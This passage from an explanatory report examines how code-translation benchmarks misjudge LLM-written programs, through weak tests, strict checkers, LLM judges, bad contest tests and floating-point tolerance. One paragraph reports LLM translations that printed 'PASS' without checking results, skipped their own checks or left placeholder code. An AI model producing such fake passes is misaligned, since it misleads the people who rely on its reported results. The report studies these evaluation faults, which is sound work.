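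Programs that people wrote independently are harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. When both programs were in the same language, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly identified 80–84% of equivalent pairs and 83–93% of non-equivalent pairs. It sometimes changed its verdict when asked again with the same settings, and it accepted more wrong programs on harder problems. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but none of these studies measures their overall accuracy.

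Many of the labels in these benchmarks also came from tests. CETBench counts a change as harmless if the program still passes the problem's tests, and Li, Wei and colleagues warn that accepted contest solutions may contain undetected bugs. *CodeWalk* (2026) ran pairs from an older collection on two sets of generated tests. Of the 852 pairs labelled "not equivalent", only 159 showed a difference on both sets. Some of the others may differ on inputs that neither set included.

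### A verdict and a counterexample

A judge that is right most of the time can still make a benchmark score less accurate. In the earlier example, the strong model had 95 passing translations, of which 90 were correct and 5 were wrong. A judge with o4-mini's accuracy on Java pairs (84% when the programs are equivalent and 89% when they differ) would reject about 4 of the 5 wrong translations, but also about 14 of the 90 correct ones. The score would fall from 95% to about 76%, which is further from the true 90%.

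A counterexample avoids this problem because anyone can run it. If the judge has to supply an input for every rejection, a tester can run both programs on it and discard the rejection if the input is invalid or the outputs match. Most of the 14 correct translations would then be safe from rejection, while a wrong translation would still fail if the judge found an input on which the outputs differ. ProbeGen works this way.

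Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, used an LLM's verdicts without this step. They translated programs for graphics processors and other parallel hardware, and accepted a translation if it finished normally and did not print a failure message. Of 999 programs, 700 passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash then reviewed the code and output, and rejected 117 of the 700 (17%).

Some of the reasons are easy to confirm. In 31 cases the LLM found placeholder code instead of the real calculation, and in 25 the program had skipped its own check of the answer. One translation printed "PASS" even though its code no longer compared the result with the reference. The original acceptance rule was also very weak, so comparing the outputs with the source program's might have caught many of these errors without an LLM.

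An LLM's claim that two programs are equivalent is harder to confirm than a claim that they differ, because no single input can prove it. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses a formal tool to check the LLM's explanation. The tool requires selected variables to have equivalent values when the programs end, which is stricter than requiring the same output. For example, a Python loop over `range(3)` leaves its counter at 2, while a `while` loop that does the same work usually leaves it at 3. If the counter is one of the selected variables, the check fails even though both programs print the same result.

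## Correct translations that are rejected

Stronger tests and equivalence checks usually lower a benchmark's score, but a lower score is not always more accurate. For example, a test suite that rejected every program would never accept a wrong one, but every system would score 0%. A stricter evaluation is an improvement only if it catches more wrong programs without rejecting too many correct ones.

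### Failures caused by the evaluation

*Beyond Translation Accuracy* looks for correct programs among the translations that failed on CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus. About 600 of GPT-4o's 6,164 translations failed. Rabbi and colleagues examined 150 failures and attributed a failure to the evaluation if the unchanged translation passed once they had corrected the compile command, the settings or the test.

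One cause is the missing mathematics flag mentioned earlier. If a C program calls the power function `pow`, for example, the first of these commands can fail where the second succeeds:

```
gcc program.c -o program
gcc program.c -o program -lm
```

Programs that use GMP, a library for very large whole numbers, need a flag too. If a C translation of a Python program used GMP to avoid overflow, a benchmark without the flag would reject it because it would not compile. The same benchmark would accept a less careful translation that used a 32-bit `int`, if the only test used small numbers.

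Other translations ran out of time because the benchmark kept a limit meant for a faster language. For example, if a C++ program takes half a second and the limit is two seconds, a Python translation that uses the same method but runs 30 times slower would take 15 seconds and fail. Rabbi and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit to the target language. The limit still has to be tight enough to catch translations that are slow because of a mistake, so it could be based on the running time of a known correct program in the target language.

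The EvalPlus tests are in Python, so an LLM converted them to Java to check Java translations. The conversion introduced errors in about 5–10% of cases, or 8 to 16 of the 164 problems, mostly because the two languages use different types. Naming the Java types in the prompt reduced the error rate to less than 1%. BabelCoder failed 14 of the 164 problems. If 5–10% of its converted tests had errors, those errors could explain many of the failures.

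### Failures caused by the LLM

The study separates faults in the evaluation setup from faults that vary between LLMs. It puts test conversion in the second group because an LLM converted the tests. But a correct translation is still correct when it fails a faulty test, and a benchmark score should measure whether the translated program works.

| Cause of failure | Is the program correct? |
|---|---|
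| Compile command lacks a library flag | Yes |
| Time limit comes from a faster language | Yes |
| Converted test is wrong | Yes |
| LLM's answer mixes explanations with the code | Yes, if a script can extract the code |
| Program never calls its main routine | No, it prints nothing |
| Java program uses Python's `%` unchanged | No, if negative numbers are valid |

Rabbi and colleagues point out that a simple script could detect when a program never calls its main routine and add the call. A benchmark could reasonably allow this, but it would then be scoring the LLM and the script together. They put the frequency of this fault at about 5% in one place and less than 1% in another.

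Scripts that clean up an LLM's answer can also reject correct code. *CodeTransBenchmark* removes explanations by scoring how much each line looks like code, and renames the main Java class to match its file. If it finds neither a public class nor one named `Main`, it marks the translation as unsuccessful. Java requires neither, so this rule could reject a working program.

Rabbi and colleagues do not say how many of the 150 failures came from each cause, and they give no corrected score. Their annotators' samples also did not overlap. About 9.7% of the translations failed, so removing false failures could raise the score by at most 9.7 points. If a fifth of the failures were false, the score would rise by about two points.

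Even that correction could be too large, because a CodeNet translation that passes after a change to the compile command has still passed only one test and may be wrong.

### Contest tests that reject correct solutions

The tests are a bigger problem in the CodeContests dataset. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the Python solutions that the dataset lists as correct on its tests. For 35 of 122 problems (29%), at least one listed solution failed. A few of the failing solutions may be wrong, since contest websites accept some wrong programs, but Brown and colleagues also found two faults in the tests. Some problems have several correct answers, but their tests accept only one. For other problems, the random changes used to create new tests produced invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem specifies a positive number.

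Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found the same faults on a much larger scale. They checked 1.18 million of the dataset's generated tests against the problem statements, and only 67.1% had valid inputs. They also ran solutions that contest websites had already judged, and on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct ones.

The manual review that found only 2 wrong programs among 50 could not detect this fault, because it covered only programs that had passed.

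Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the problems in their validation set have several right answers. For these problems, they accepted only the output that most people's solutions gave. This could be especially unfair to a translation. If the source program in the earlier shortest-route example prints a valid route that few other solutions choose, a perfect translation will print the same route and fail.

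### How stronger checks reject correct translations

Equivalence checkers can make the same kinds of error, and a study of the VERT checker shows how often. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, translated the 519 C programs in VERT's benchmark into Rust with a recent LLM. AI agents then tried to prove each translation correct, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. They succeeded for 486 translations. VERT accepted only 152 of these, gave no result for 214, and reported a counterexample for the other 120. All 120 counterexamples were false:

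| Reason for the false counterexample | Translations |
|---|---|
| The input was invalid, such as an array with the wrong length | 65 |
| VERT required equal results even where C leaves the behaviour undefined | 32 |
| VERT changed the program before checking it, for example by making its numbers less precise | 23 |

VERT therefore gave a false counterexample for 25% of the translations known to be correct. If a benchmark also counted the cases without a result as failures, it would reject 69% of the correct translations.

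The new method also produced false counterexamples. Of the 26 it reported, Kim and colleagues judged 23 false after reading the code, mostly because a number overflowed in a way that C leaves undefined. The three real ones would matter to few users, since one needs a string of more than four billion characters and the other two appear only when the computer runs out of memory.

Translations written by people also fail strict checks. In *Translating C To Rust* (2024), participants wrote 31 Rust translations and reported that the translations passed their own tests. On automatically generated inputs, 27 of the 31 behaved differently from the C program more than half the time. Some differences came from text encoding and output formatting and may not matter for the inputs the programs were meant to handle.

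Comparing output too literally can also cause correct translations to be rejected. Hassnain re-tested 93 short programs translated by the RustMap system. RustMap's own comparison of complete logs showed a difference in every program. Hassnain ignored spacing, letter case and small numerical differences, counted 13 programs as wrong, and set aside six that performed a different task.

The order of a list can also differ without affecting correctness. Brown and colleagues found this in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems for LLMs to fix. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the LLMs' solutions passed on one run and failed on the next because the order of the items changed.

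Comparisons of decimal numbers need some tolerance because computers round at each step. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A translation that adds the same numbers in a different order could fail an exact comparison. For some of the systems, Hassnain accepts differences of up to about one part in a million. A much looser tolerance would hide real mistakes, such as the earlier rounding error that turned 2.67 into 2.68.

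A faulty source program can also cause a correct translation to be rejected. Hassnain tested 100 translations by AdaTrans, a system that repairs its Rust programs until they match the expected outputs of contest-style problems. For 7 of the 100 problems, the original C program does not give those outputs. An exact translation would fail, and the repair process would make it behave differently from the C program. Three translations gave the expected outputs where the C program did not, so Hassnain counts them as defective.

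### Validators, agreement and output checkers

Wang and colleagues had an LLM write two programs for each problem: a generator to produce test inputs and a validator to check them. If the validator rejected an input, the LLM had to correct the generator. Their dataset averaged only 25 tests per problem, compared with about 101 in the original, but had over 80% more problems with accurate verdicts.

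Validators can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which it should accept. This can expose a validator that is too strict, but not one that fails to enforce a limit. To find both faults, *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM write invalid inputs that the validator might accept and unusual valid inputs that it might reject. People still had to write or repair the checking programs in fewer than 5% of cases, mainly for hard problems.

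Removing invalid inputs can make a test suite look weaker. When Shi and colleagues removed them, the share of wrong solutions that the tests rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some wrong solutions had been failing only on invalid inputs. Hassnain saw a larger effect when fuzzing 36 Rust functions with known defects. The fuzzer reported failures in 24 of them, but only 6 of those failures were real differences from the C code. In the other 18, the fuzzer had not found the actual defect.

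Running several known correct solutions can remove some bad tests without a validator. Chambon and colleagues kept a set of 15 generated inputs only if at least two accepted solutions gave the same output for every input, and then applied stricter filters. They dropped ambiguous problems instead of writing a checker for each one. Only 2,723 of 12,275 problems remained after filtering, though many of the others lacked the correct and incorrect Python solutions that the method requires.

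A benchmark can keep problems that have several right answers if it uses a custom output checker. For the shortest-route problem, the checker would check that every step of the printed route exists and that the total length is the shortest possible. A correct translation would then pass even if it printed a different route from the source program.

ProbeGen's LLM filter avoids the need for a separate checker for each problem. The filter should ignore a test with a negative number of students, for example, but other cases are harder to judge. In one task, two programs that count words ignoring case disagree on Greek text because capital sigma has two lower-case forms. The difference might not matter in a student exercise, but it could be a bug in software for international use.

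The filter needs an extra LLM call for each difference. It keeps some differences that do not matter and may discard some that do. Allamanis and Yin did not review the discarded differences, so it is unknown how many were real mistakes.

### When the two errors cancel

Shi and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same 1,000 problems as they improved the tests. The table below applies their rates to an imaginary system that writes 10,000 programs, of which 8,000 are correct, so its true score is 80%.

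| Test suite | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Total misjudged | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 373 | 356 | 729 | 79.8% |
| With better validators and output checkers | 270 | 319 | 589 | 80.5% |
| With new counterexamples as well | 290 | 79 | 369 | 77.9% |

The original tests misclassify 729 programs, but their score is almost exactly right because the wrong programs they accept nearly offset the correct ones they reject. The final tests misclassify only about half as many, but they reject far more correct programs (290) than they accept wrong ones, so their score is two points too low. Some of those 290 may actually be wrong, because the study relied on the contest websites' verdicts to decide which programs were correct.

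The balance also depends on the system being tested. Suppose a benchmark with one test per problem accepts half of all wrong translations, close to the rough estimate from BabelCoder's results, and rejects 5% of correct ones. The 5% is an assumption, since no study has measured this rate for CodeNet.

| True score | Correct translations rejected, out of 1,000 | Wrong translations accepted, out of 1,000 | Reported score |
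|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 150 | 81.5% |
| 91% | 45 or 46 | 45 | 91% |
| 98% | 49 | 10 | 94.1% |

The same benchmark overstates the weakest system's score by 11.5 points and understates the strongest system's by 3.9 points. Adding tests would help with the first error, but most of the strongest system's misjudged programs are correct translations, which would still be rejected with more tests.
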